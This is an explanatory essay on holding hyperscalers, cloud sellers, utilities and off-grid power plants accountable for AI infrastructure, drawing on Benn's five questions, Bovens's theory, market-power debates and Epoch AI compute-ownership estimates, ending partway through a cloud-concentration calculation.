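# Holding private companies to account for the computing and energy infrastructure behind AI

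## Five questions for the powerful, and what counts as an answer

Artificial intelligence depends on specialised chips, the buildings that house them, and the electricity that powers and cools them. The industry calls the chips' processing capacity "compute". A data centre is a building full of servers, together with its power supply and cooling. Most organisations that build or use AI rent compute over a network from a company that owns data centres, an arrangement known as the cloud. The largest owners, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, with Oracle included in some counts. Their demand for electricity now influences which power plants and power lines get built, and who pays for them.

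Holding such a company to account means having someone with authority question it, judge its answers and act on that judgement. Legislators, regulators, councillors, journalists and voters can each do part of this. The British politician Tony Benn left a good list of questions to start from.

### Benn's questions

Benn was a Labour member of Parliament for about fifty years, a socialist who had served as minister of technology and later of energy. On 22 March 2001, shortly before he retired, MPs were debating how to elect their Speaker. Benn warned them that this might be his last speech, asked their indulgence if he strayed from the subject, and offered "five little democratic questions" to put to any powerful person. Hansard's *Election of a Speaker*, the official record of the debate, has them in this order:

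1. "What power have you got?" This covers whatever the person can do, or can make others do.
2. "Where did you get it from?" Votes, laws, money, inheritance and force are all possible sources.
3. "In whose interests do you exercise it?" Those who gain from a decision may not be those who bear its cost.
4. "To whom are you accountable?" Somebody must be in a position to demand an explanation.
5. "And how can we get rid of you?" For a government, an election settles the matter.

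Benn used the last question as a test, telling the House that people who cannot get rid of those who govern them "do not live in a democratic system". The journalist John Nichols, who knew Benn for 25 years, thought the fifth question was Benn's favourite. He recalled in The Nation's *Tony Benn and the Five Essential Questions of Democracy* (2014) that Benn wrote all five on the chalkboards of classrooms and lecture halls.

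The speech is remembered as his farewell, and The Independent labelled it valedictory when it printed a shortened text four days later as *Parliament must listen to the people outside*. However, *Mr Tony Benn*, Hansard's index of his contributions, lists several more that April and May.

Benn's examples of powerful people were Adolf Hitler, Joseph Stalin and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. He included Gates deliberately, having just named the multinationals among the unelected forces that Parliament had to cope with, alongside the media, Brussels and the World Trade Organisation. Eaton (2014), in a collection of Benn's sayings for the New Statesman, quotes another version in which the newspaper owner Rupert Murdoch takes Gates's place. Nichols also remembered Benn aiming the questions at people with economic and social power as well as political power. People dispute whether voters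 are entitled to ask a private firm the fifth question, but Benn plainly meant them to.

The fourth question has a weakness because almost any company can reply that it is accountable to its shareholders, its customers and the communities where it operates, and the reply sounds complete. We need a stricter definition of "accountable" to see what the reply leaves out.

### What accountability requires

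In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained that "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to be able to check whether a given official or organisation was accountable, so he narrowed the word to a relationship between two parties. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, a person or body that can question the actor and pass judgement on its replies. The actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a minister or a journalist.

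Bovens insisted that the actor must face possible consequences, because otherwise it is merely handing over information. The forum does not have to punish anyone, and the consequences do not have to be legal. He counted fines and vetoes, but also a minister's resignation and a ruined reputation. Another body can impose the consequences, as when an auditor exposes waste and leaves parliament to act.

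Companies often publish information or consult the public in place of being accountable, but neither practice meets this definition. Published information helps a forum do its work, but Bovens held that openness alone is not accountability, since nobody in particular has to examine what is published. Consultation gathers opinions before a decision, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. A public meeting about a planned data centre may be worth holding, but it gives the residents who speak no right to an explanation once the centre is built.

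Suppose a company owns a large data centre outside a small town. Every year it publishes a ninety-page report covering its worldwide electricity and water use, its renewable energy purchases, its code of conduct and its grants to schools. A resident writes to ask how much power the local site draws on a winter evening and who paid for the new substation. The company replies with a link to the report, which has no figures for individual sites. On Bovens's definition, the company is an actor and has given some explanation, but the resident cannot compel an answer, no one with authority has to read the report, and nothing happens to the company if the answer is poor.

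Now suppose the state requires a regulator to approve the site's electricity contract. The company may publish far less than before, perhaps a twelve-page filing with some lines blacked out, but be more accountable, because the regulator can call witnesses, ask for the winter-evening figure under oath and reject the contract.

The annual report can still lead to accountability of a kind, because Bovens allows for informal forums and informal consequences. Reporters can read the report, press the company on the gaps and damage its standing if it stonewalls. This accountability is weak, though, because it lasts only as long as the company feels obliged to respond. Bovens doubted whether interest groups and citizens' panels always amount to full forums, since they often lack the power to judge and sanction. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguished accountability as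 a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can hold the organisation to account. The company in the example may well have the virtue, but the townspeople need a forum that can hold it to account.

Bovens was writing about bodies that exercise public authority, mainly the European Union. His definition also fits companies fairly well, but it requires an identifiable actor, which is often the hardest thing to find in the infrastructure behind AI.

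### From chip to power plant

Between a user's request to an AI system and the fuel that powers the reply there are usually six links, and several different owners.

**Chips.** Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips and pays manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. Google and Amazon also design their own. The finished chips belong to whoever buys them, most often a cloud company.

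A hyperscaler may own its data centre or lease it from a specialist such as Kao Data. An executive told a House of Commons committee that Kao Data is a privately owned business that develops and operates data centres across the UK. The company named on a planning application may therefore be one that few residents have heard of.

**Cloud service.** This is the software and contracts through which customers rent processing time. The best-known AI laboratories are largely customers at this link. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Laboratories also commission buildings through partners. In *The AI surge*, the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility notes a $50 billion data-centre plan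 that Anthropic announced with Fluidstack, and puts the spending commitments of OpenAI's data-centre partners at $800 billion.

A **utility** sells the site its electricity. In the United States, it is usually a regulated local monopoly. Shareholders own most of the big US utilities, and cities or customer cooperatives own many of the rest. A state utility commission, elected or appointed, approves the investments and prices of the shareholder-owned companies. In Britain and the European Union, the law separates selling electricity from running the wires.

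**Grid.** High-voltage lines carry power over long distances, and local wires deliver it. In the United States, utilities and transmission companies own the lines, but in much of the country a separate regional operator directs the flow of power. National Grid, a listed company, owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, while a publicly owned operator balances supply and demand. The national transmission companies in France and the Netherlands are publicly owned.

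**Power plant.** The owner may be the utility, an independent power producer or a state company. Hyperscalers commonly sign long contracts for a plant's output without owning the plant. Some data-centre developers instead put generators on their own site with no connection to the public grid, which is called off-grid supply. This removes the utility from the chain, and with it much of the regulator's reason to examine the project.

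With so many owners, a simple complaint can be passed along repeatedly. The laboratory refers the resident to its cloud provider, which refers her to the building's landlord, which points to the utility, which points to the commission's approval. Bovens called this "the problem of many hands" when it occurs inside public organisations. He described how a forum can hold responsible the organisation as a single actor, whoever is at the top, or each individual for what they contributed. He also considered holding any member responsible for the whole, but thought this unfair except in small bodies such as cabinets. For a chain of separate companies, it works better to take one company at a time and ask who signed its contract with the next, and whether that person could have refused.

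Companies face the reverse of this problem, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. They answer to several forums at once, each with its own criteria. A competition authority looks at how a cloud company treats its customers, a utility commission at electricity prices, and a council at land, noise and traffic. Each might be satisfied on the matters it covers while nobody has judged the project as a whole.

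### Where to look for the answers

Each of Benn's questions has its own paper trail. Most of these documents exist already, for reasons that have nothing to do with him.

| Benn's question | Documents to ask for | Facts to look for in them |
|---|---|---|
| What power have you got? | Annual reports and stock-exchange filings; competition authorities' market studies; requests to connect to the grid; water permits | Megawatts running and on order; the site's share of the local utility's demand; what it costs a customer to leave |
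| Where did you get it from? | Merger decisions; land sales and planning permissions; tax-relief agreements; government contracts; loan agreements | Which public body granted what, when and on what conditions; the value of any public money |
| In whose interests do you exercise it? | Articles of incorporation; the statement that US companies send shareholders before the annual meeting; electricity supply contracts; utilities' price applications | Who holds a majority of the votes; what executives' bonuses depend on; who pays for new lines and plants |
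| To whom are you accountable? | Statutes, licences and permits; utility commissions' case files; competition orders; court judgments | Which body can compel an answer, when it last did so, and the largest penalty it can impose |
| How can we get rid of you? | Expiry and termination clauses in permits, leases and contracts; rules for removing directors; laws on breaking up or taking over companies | Who can use the power, at what notice and cost, and whether anyone ever has |

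In the fifth row, "getting rid of" a company can mean removing its directors, withdrawing its permit, taking one's business elsewhere or splitting it up. Different people hold these powers, so a questioner should settle which one is at issue before accepting any answer.

Some of the documents will be confidential. Electricity contracts often reach the public with the prices blacked out, and some councillors sign non-disclosure agreements before they see a developer's plans. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for AI laboratories that suits this case well. An organisation may keep the contents of a record secret for a stated reason and a stated period, but may not hide the fact that the record exists. A councillor who cannot see a contract can still ask who the parties are, when they signed it and when the secrecy ends.

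### When an answer is good enough

Having the right document does not guarantee a usable answer, since companies employ people to write replies that commit them to nothing. *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint from October 2026, has the most practical test available for telling the difference. Rosenbacke and colleagues require four things of an answer:

- **A named decision owner.** This is a person with defined authority who can later explain the decision. A committee or a job title will not do.
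- **A date.** The organisation gives the day on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
- **A number.** Somebody outside the organisation must be able to measure it.
- **A power to stop that someone has used or tested.** Independent observers should have watched any test. If nobody has used or tested the power, the organisation says so.

They count a reply that lacks any of the four as a non-answer and would publish it under that label. On the last item, they call an untried power to stop "a claim, not a fact", and would rather read an admission that an organisation has never stopped anything than a description of its procedures. They warn against ranking organisations by how often those organisations stop things, because many stops may mean vigilant supervision or bad work upstream. They put the most trust in the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them.

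They wrote the standard for the laboratories that build the most advanced AI models, with decisions such as training or releasing a model in mind. They also want investors, governments and the companies that use AI to face the same questions, but they do not work out how the test applies to substations or supply contracts. Applying it to those extends their proposal and requires some adaptation.

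If the company tells the resident who asked about the substation that it is committed to paying its fair share and works closely with local partners, its reply has none of the four parts of an answer. A good answer might look like this invented example. The company names its head of energy, who signed a fifteen-year contract on 3 March. The company pays the full $90 million cost of the substation, and a minimum monthly bill whether or not it uses the power. The utility can order the site to cut its demand by 100 megawatts at ten minutes' notice. The utility tested this in July, with the regulator's engineers watching, and demand fell by 94 megawatts.

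The resident can check every part of that answer, and she can also see what is missing. The utility can cut the site's power use for an hour, but nobody outside the company is given the power to close the site or refuse its expansion. The answer deals well with who pays but hardly touches Benn's fifth question, and it matters a great deal who can stop a site. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about the laboratories, where in most cases outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot halt anything.

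A data centre's grid connection, its highest actual demand and its average demand can differ widely, and a company can quote whichever figure suits it. The utility's meter is a better source than a press release, and the definition of the reported figure should stay the same from year to year. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect organisations to game such figures as soon as they matter, and want any change in the counting rules published.

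Nobody has yet shown that the standard works. It comes from a preprint, and its authors concede that the governance theory behind their proposals does not establish that they would succeed. Three of the authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. They also see a danger in naming individuals, because a person with too much exposure will choose whichever decision is easiest to defend. Still, a well-run company would already have most of what the test requires on file, and a questioner can apply the test without a new law.

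However, it cannot supply a forum. Drawing on Bovens's work, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a record of who decided what gives "answerability, not accountability", and that the name on it "is decoration" if the record can change nothing. They expect every laboratory to say it supports their questions and most to publish fluent answers that no one can check. A utility commissioner or councillor who receives such an answer from a data-centre company can at least follow their recommendation to say publicly which of the four parts is missing and ask the question again.

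## Why put democratic questions to a private company

A company asked Benn's five questions can reply that it is not a government. A minister makes rules that bind people who voted against her, whereas a company owns buildings and sells services to people who choose to buy them. On this view, which is right in some cases, the company answers to its shareholders, its customers and the general law, and a councillor who asks for more is overstepping.

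### The company's case

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known version of the argument in a New York Times essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the company as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who sacrifices profit to a social cause is spending other people's money, which Friedman likened to imposing a tax and deciding how to spend it. Shareholders can dismiss an executive who does this, and customers and workers can go to another firm. In Bovens's terms, the executive already answers to a forum that can impose consequences.

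The argument also rests on consent. In Friedman's ideal market nobody can coerce anybody else, because each party to a deal either benefits from it or stays out. The best recent application of this idea to the cloud comes from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, had provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft dominated the UK market. Manne, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) replied in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* that a large market share does not show that anyone is being harmed. Amazon's share of worldwide spending on basic rented computing, they noted, had fallen from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2021. They also cited a 2023 industry survey in which 70% of companies using the cloud had more than one supplier, so a supplier that raises its prices or lets quality slip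 risks losing work to a rival. They saw high profits as a reward for risky investment and an incentive for new competitors to enter. They argued that regulators might reasonably judge the profits of an energy or water company by a fixed standard, but not those of an industry that is still changing so fast. However, most of their figures predate the surge in spending on AI.

The fullest case for leaving data centres to the market is *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026). Depp borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, who share it through prices. Depp argues that the right place for a data centre depends on spare power, fibre routes, water, land prices and how long customers will wait, and that no official knows all of this. He admits that no hyperscaler knows the best mix of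 power sources for 2035 either, but argues that a firm pays for its own wrong guess, while a government mandate spreads the cost over everyone subject to it.

Depp, though an opponent, accepts that residents may ask about noise, water, air pollution, electricity bills and tax relief, and that hyperscalers do not always strike defensible bargains. He would charge each project for the costs it causes and enforce the general law, without stopping the industry. The Beacon Center, a free-market think tank in Tennessee, likewise opposes both bans and subsidies, and would have neighbours who suffer real harm sue for nuisance. Property rights can also protect residents. *Stealing land in data center fight*, a Washington Examiner article, argues that a company unable to persuade a farmer to sell should offer more money or build elsewhere.

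The argument against public scrutiny is strongest for off-grid supply. *The Case for Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Lyons, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, proposes a new class of private power company exempt from price and entry regulation. These off-grid companies would sell only to customers who sign up voluntarily and can manage their own risks. If a plant failed or its customer disappeared, households on the public grid would not pay. Fisher and Lyons conclude that a regulator has no reason to examine the electricity contracts of multinational companies that negotiate global supply chains. Lyons runs a group that campaigns for the policy, but that does not make the reasoning wrong.

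### What the argument leaves out

Friedman's essay supports a larger public role than people who cite it tend to notice. He criticized executives who take on public purposes by themselves, and he thought the political process should decide on taxes and spending for purposes such as pollution control. He wanted companies to pursue profit within "the rules of the game", by which he meant open competition without deception or fraud. A legislature that questions a company before writing a law is doing work he assigned to the political process.

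Friedman's comparison with taxation also applies to what some companies charge. If a household can buy electricity from only one firm, and that firm adds to its bill the cost of a power line built for someone else, the household is paying something very like a tax to people it did not elect. By Friedman's reasoning, somebody politically accountable should control the charge. He might still have disliked that remedy, since in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) he reluctantly concluded that, where monopoly is unavoidable, an unregulated private one may be less bad than a regulated or a public one.

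The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato raises a different difficulty in Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), arguing that when a few companies control a technology others depend on, their market power can become a power to set rules. A firm that helps write the rules cannot defend itself simply by saying that it follows them. Fortunato does not measure this tendency, so the claim needs checking law by law.

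That still leaves open who may demand an account. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane give two answers in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005). Under delegation, power-holders answer to whoever entrusted them with power, and under participation, they answer to the people their decisions affect. An elected government answers to the same public under both, because its voters are also the people subject to its laws.

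For a company, the two answers can differ. Shareholders entrust managers with the company, so delegation seems to support Friedman. But Grant and Keohane point out that shareholders have a common interest in profit and little reason to object when the firm gains at outsiders' expense. They also find that bad publicity restrains companies with famous brands more than anonymous ones. Little-known data centre owners therefore face less pressure.

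Delegation can also give the public grounds to question a company. The state grants a utility its exclusive territory, and a data centre may depend on tax relief or planning permission. The public body that granted these can ask what the company did with them, even if it owns little or none of the company.

Participation needs a limit, because almost everyone is affected by something. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at meetings of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. They were writing about world politics, where no single public exists to hold anyone to account. A town or state has a defined public, which makes participation easier to organise, but it still has to decide which effects entitle people to take part.

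In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that private relationships can involve government, which exists wherever some people can give orders to others and back them with sanctions. Government is private when those who take the orders have no say in them and no standing to demand reasons. She focuses on employers, who can dismiss workers for what they wear, say or do, sometimes outside working hours. Workers can resign, but she argues that this does not stop employers from governing them, just as Italians' freedom to emigrate did not stop Mussolini from being a dictator. In her account, the right to leave limits power, but the governed also need the rule of law, protected rights and a voice.

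Her definition covers only part of the infrastructure behind AI. Noise from a data centre's fans harms its neighbours, but it isn't a form of government, because the data centre gives them no orders. Cloud companies come closer to governing, since they set terms of use and can cut off customers who break them. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) cites Amazon's suspension of Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Amazon made the decision alone, saying that Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. But Parler found another host and was back online in about five weeks, so customers can sometimes escape a cloud company's rule.

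Some writers go further and compare technology companies to the East India Company, which had its own army. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a legal review essay that makes this comparison, acknowledges that today's companies lack that degree of economic or military power. The case for questioning them does not depend on their having that much power.

### How American law drew the line

For almost sixty years, American courts tried to define which businesses a state may regulate as more than ordinary private property. In the 1870s, grain from the Midwest passed through Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen large grain warehouses and agreed on their prices. Illinois set a maximum charge, and one of the firms, Munn & Scott, challenged it. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite revived an old English phrase, property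 "affected with a public interest", and reasoned that an owner who puts property to a use on which the public depends must accept some public control while that use continues.

Justice Stephen Field warned in his dissent that the public has some interest in nearly every business, so Waite's principle would leave all property at the mercy of a legislative majority. Later judges tried to limit the principle to a closed list of businesses. In the 1920s the Court struck down price controls on theatre tickets and petrol because it did not think those businesses were on the list.

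The Supreme Court abandoned its list of businesses "affected with a public interest" during the Depression. New York had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk, and Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although the dairy trade was neither a monopoly nor a utility. Justice Owen Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of such businesses, and that a state could regulate any industry for an adequate reason and by reasonable means.

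Since *Nebbia*, US constitutional law has left the choice largely to legislatures. A company cannot defeat a price law just by arguing that its business is private, though it can still object to unfair procedures or to prices so low that they confiscate its property. But the ruling does not settle whether regulation is wise. Nebbia was convicted of selling milk too cheaply, and the law he broke protected milk producers at the expense of their customers, which is the sort of result free-market critics expect from regulators.

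In *The New Utilities* (2018), the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman argues that a service is infrastructure deserving special public oversight when large scale gives its suppliers an advantage, many other activities depend on it, and its users are vulnerable to exclusion or exploitation. Size therefore matters less to Rahman than dependence, so a small water company could meet his criteria while a huge soft drink maker would not.

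### A threshold test

These sources suggest three questions to settle before asking Benn's:

1. Is the service necessary, either because people cannot reasonably do without it or because much else depends on it?
2. Is it hard to leave, because no other supplier exists or because moving costs so much that customers put up with bad terms?
3. Do people with no contract bear significant effects that they cannot decline?

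A yes to only one of the first two questions is not enough. Bread is necessary, but shoppers can go to another baker. A gym membership may be hard to cancel, but nobody needs one. When a service is both necessary and hard to leave, customers can no longer protect themselves by refusing the deal, so they have a claim to an account of its prices, terms and reliability.

Effects on outsiders count even without the other two, but they support a narrower claim. Residents kept awake by cooling fans may demand an explanation and perhaps the power to have the fans changed, but they have no claim over the company's pricing or research plans.

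The example of the petrol buyer and OPEC shows why "effects" needs a further restriction. The term should cover only physical harm and costs that someone decides to assign to a particular group. That includes a utility putting the cost of a data centre's substation on household bills, but not a rise in the price of copper because data centres buy so much of it, which is ordinary competition. Auctions for power capacity fall in between, because data centres push up the price by adding demand, but the auction rules spread the increase over customers who took no part in the auction. In such cases, the body that wrote the rules should be the first to explain the increase.

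No court or regulator uses the test in this form. It shows who can fairly ask a company to account for itself, but whether they can legally enforce that claim depends on the statutes. The four cases below have different results.

| Company | Necessary? | Hard to leave? | Effects on people with no contract? | What it should have to account for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly electric utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prices, investment, reliability, pollution and land use |
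| Cloud seller | For many organisations | Often, but disputed | Yes, when a failure spreads | Terms for leaving, reliability, treatment of customers, and its sites |
| Firm building compute only for its own use | It sells no such service | It has no customers to keep | Depends on the site | The site's effects, including costs passed to ratepayers |
| Off-grid power plant | To its own customers | They accepted that risk | Usually | Air, noise, water and safety |

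**The utility** meets every part of the test, and the law often makes it hard to leave. North Carolina generally lets only utilities and electric cooperatives sell power to the public, a restriction that the John Locke Foundation's *Powering Data Centers Needs Less Bureaucracy, More Freedom* criticizes. A household there cannot meaningfully consent to its supplier, because its only alternatives are to move or to generate its own power. Perhaps the state should let competitors in, as Fisher and Lyons would argue, but until it does, customers need a commission to question the monopoly for them.

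The cloud seller is the hardest case. In October 2025, failures at Amazon and Microsoft locked some people out of their bank accounts and took down airline and shop websites, as Asad Ramzanali recounts in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. Few of those people had a cloud contract. They could complain to the bank, and the bank could complain to its supplier, so ordinary contracts provided some accountability. But a bank's contract covers only its own service, not the danger that its competitors, its payment processor and its customers' phones all rely on the same supplier.

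The evidence on whether customers can leave a cloud supplier looks contradictory because the two sides measure different things. Manne and colleagues count companies that use several suppliers, while the CMA found that only about 1% of customers switch in a year, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. A company that keeps its email with Microsoft and its database with Amazon has two suppliers but may be unable to leave either. Complaining may also be risky. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) notes that the parent companies of the big three sellers can be a customer's supplier, competitor and investor at once.

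Nie and colleagues want state utility commissions to oversee the cloud, with open prices and equal treatment of customers. The test supports asking about equal treatment, reliability and the cost of leaving. It does not yet support government-set prices, because several large sellers compete for new customers, who have a choice that a household on a monopoly grid lacks.

**The firm that builds compute for itself** has the best claim to be left alone, at least in its internal decisions. Nobody depends on buying its processing time, so it owes outsiders no explanation of which models it trains, how it divides its chips or why it refuses to rent them to a rival. Friedman's answer holds here, and the board and shareholders are the right people to ask. But if the firm's site needs a new power line that other customers may end up paying for, or takes scarce water, the people affected can question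 the firm about it. The firm's products might also pass the test separately. A search engine that millions rely on is still open to scrutiny when its owner also owns the servers.

The objection largely succeeds for off-grid plants, because the argument about ratepayers doesn't apply to them. In August 2025, New Hampshire became the first state to pass a stand-alone law for off-grid electricity suppliers, exempting them from its utility commission's jurisdiction as long as they stay off the grid. The Cato Institute (2026) cites Socrates South, a project in Ohio, as proof that such laws can get large plants built. Senator Tom Cotton's bill, reported in Reason's *Data Centers Use Lots of Electricity* (2026), would exempt off-grid suppliers from federal regulation as well.

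Neighbours who signed no contract still breathe the plant's exhaust, however. Fisher and Lyons accept that environmental, building and workplace-safety laws should continue to apply, so even the strongest version of the objection leaves regulators with questions to ask. Two details of their proposal also deserve legislators' attention. They justify the exemption on the grounds that the customers are sophisticated, but the model law they recommend covers new non-residential customers in general, which could include a laundrette as well as a hyperscaler. The exemption also depends on complete separation from the grid. If the plant's owner later asks for a backup connection, other customers may again share the costs, so the utility commission should regain its powers before the plant is connected.

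## What power the company has

A company that gets Benn's first question will probably answer with its size, in dollars invested, megawatts or number of data centres. Those figures are useful, but they don't tell a questioner what the company can do to anybody. For the firms behind AI, that comes down to four powers:

- deciding who gets computing capacity when there is too little to go round
- setting prices and terms that customers have to accept
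- cutting a customer off
- choosing which town and which electricity system must make room for the next site.

A company can have one of these powers without the others. In early 2026, Meta had an enormous stock of AI chips and chose where its data centres went, but it had no cloud customers to overcharge or disconnect. A small hosting firm may have no effect on anyone's electricity bill but still be able to take a clinic's records offline in an afternoon. Each power needs different evidence, so a questioner should decide which one worries her before asking for figures.

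### Who owns the chips

No public register records who owns the world's AI chips. The best substitute is an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

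Epoch's researchers first estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon have supplied, using company accounts and analysts' estimates. They then divide the chips among owners, using sellers' disclosures, buyers' spending and press reports of large purchases. Because chips differ greatly in speed, they convert the counts into Nvidia H100 equivalents by comparing the peak number of simple calculations each chip can do per second. One of Google's recent chips does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. Where the inputs are uncertain, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with different plausible values and publish the middle result.

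Epoch AI acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimates. A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how much useful work it does on a particular task. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, so a chip credited to a technology company may belong partly to a developer or outside investors, as will be the case at Meta's Hyperion site. The estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China and include chips that have been delivered but not yet installed.

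Epoch AI has also revised its estimate of the five companies' share. An earlier version put it at about two-thirds, up from about 60% in early 2024. Both versions show much the same increase, so the direction of change is more certain than the level, and the estimates support nothing more precise than "roughly 70%". At the end of November 2026, Epoch's latest figure for the five was still the one for the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute had tripled during 2025, and Epoch expected something similar in 2026. If that happened, about two-thirds of the compute in place by the end of 2026 was added after the date of that figure.

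### Who uses them

OpenAI rents its computing mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so the 71% measures who owns the chips. Measuring who uses them requires a separate estimate.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably accounted for less than half. Epoch called these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The rest of the world's AI chips ran smaller developers' models, scientific and image software, and the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

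Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives firmer numbers. Its middle estimates, in H100 equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders can only guess how Google divides its chips among its laboratory, its search and advertising business, and its cloud customers.

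The five middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 31% of the roughly 20 million that suppliers had sold by the end of 2025. But chips take time to install. With a three-month delay, about 16 million were running, and the share is 38%. With a six-month delay, about 12 million were running, and the share is 51%. Anyone who quotes a laboratory's share of compute should therefore say whether the total is chips sold or chips running.

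### Deciding who gets capacity

The difference between owning capacity and using it matters most when capacity is short, because the owner then has to choose between customers. Capacity was short throughout 2026. Epoch reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using the capacity almost as fast as it arrived, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026).

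When chips are scarce, some go to whoever pays more. The owner allocates the rest by deciding whom to offer long reservations, which customers to serve first, and how much computing to keep for itself. Google has said that about half of its computing for AI goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers but also sells Google's own models to businesses. The rest goes to its laboratory and its own products. Nobody outside Google can check this split, and a start-up unable to get chips can't tell whether they went to a higher bidder or to Google's own engineers.

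Some of these decisions are very large. Epoch describes an agreement under which Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. With this one contract, xAI transferred about 300,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity to a competitor.

Large tenants also have power. Epoch considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the 2026 shortage, and both have added suppliers, which lets them play cloud companies off against each other. Epoch calculated that if the two had a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. This was an illustration, and Epoch doubted that such growth could last without dramatic economic change. But if anything like this happens, a university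 or small firm looking for chips will find most of them already promised to these two customers, regardless of who owns the data centers.

Ownership figures can also miss companies that control chips without owning them. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its capacity from newer specialist firms, known as neoclouds, and rents it out to its own customers. So a questioner should ask a cloud company how much capacity it controls, including what it leases. She should also ask how much of that it has promised in advance, to how many customers, and whether its own AI division waits in the same queue as other customers. The answer "we allocate capacity fairly" fails the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because it includes no number and no named person is responsible for it.

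### Setting prices and terms

Whether a seller can impose its terms depends a good deal on how many rivals it has and how big they are. Competition authorities summarise this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm scores higher than one with the same number of equal firms.

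Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, is the usual source for cloud shares. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon at 29% of worldwide spending, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% in the third quarter of 2025. A year later Amazon had lost ground to Google, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) in the trade magazine CRN.

| Seller | Share, Q3 2025 | Share squared | Share, Q3 2026 | Share squared |
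|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 841 | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20% | 400 | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 169 | 16% | 256 |
| Total for the three | 62% | 1,410 | 61% | 1,293 |

The 2025 total of 1,410 is a minimum because it omits the squared shares of the firms that held the remaining 38% of the market. If hundreds of tiny sellers split that 38%, they add almost nothing. If no other firm is bigger than Google, the index is highest when two other firms have 13% each and a third has 12%. Their squares add 169, 169 and 144, which brings the index to 1,892. Based on the three largest shares alone, the index is between 1,410 and 1,892.

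The U.S. threshold for a highly concentrated market, 1,800, falls inside that range. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission set it in their 2023 merger guidelines. The second Trump administration decided to keep those guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. The agencies generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated, according to The Fashion Law's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*.

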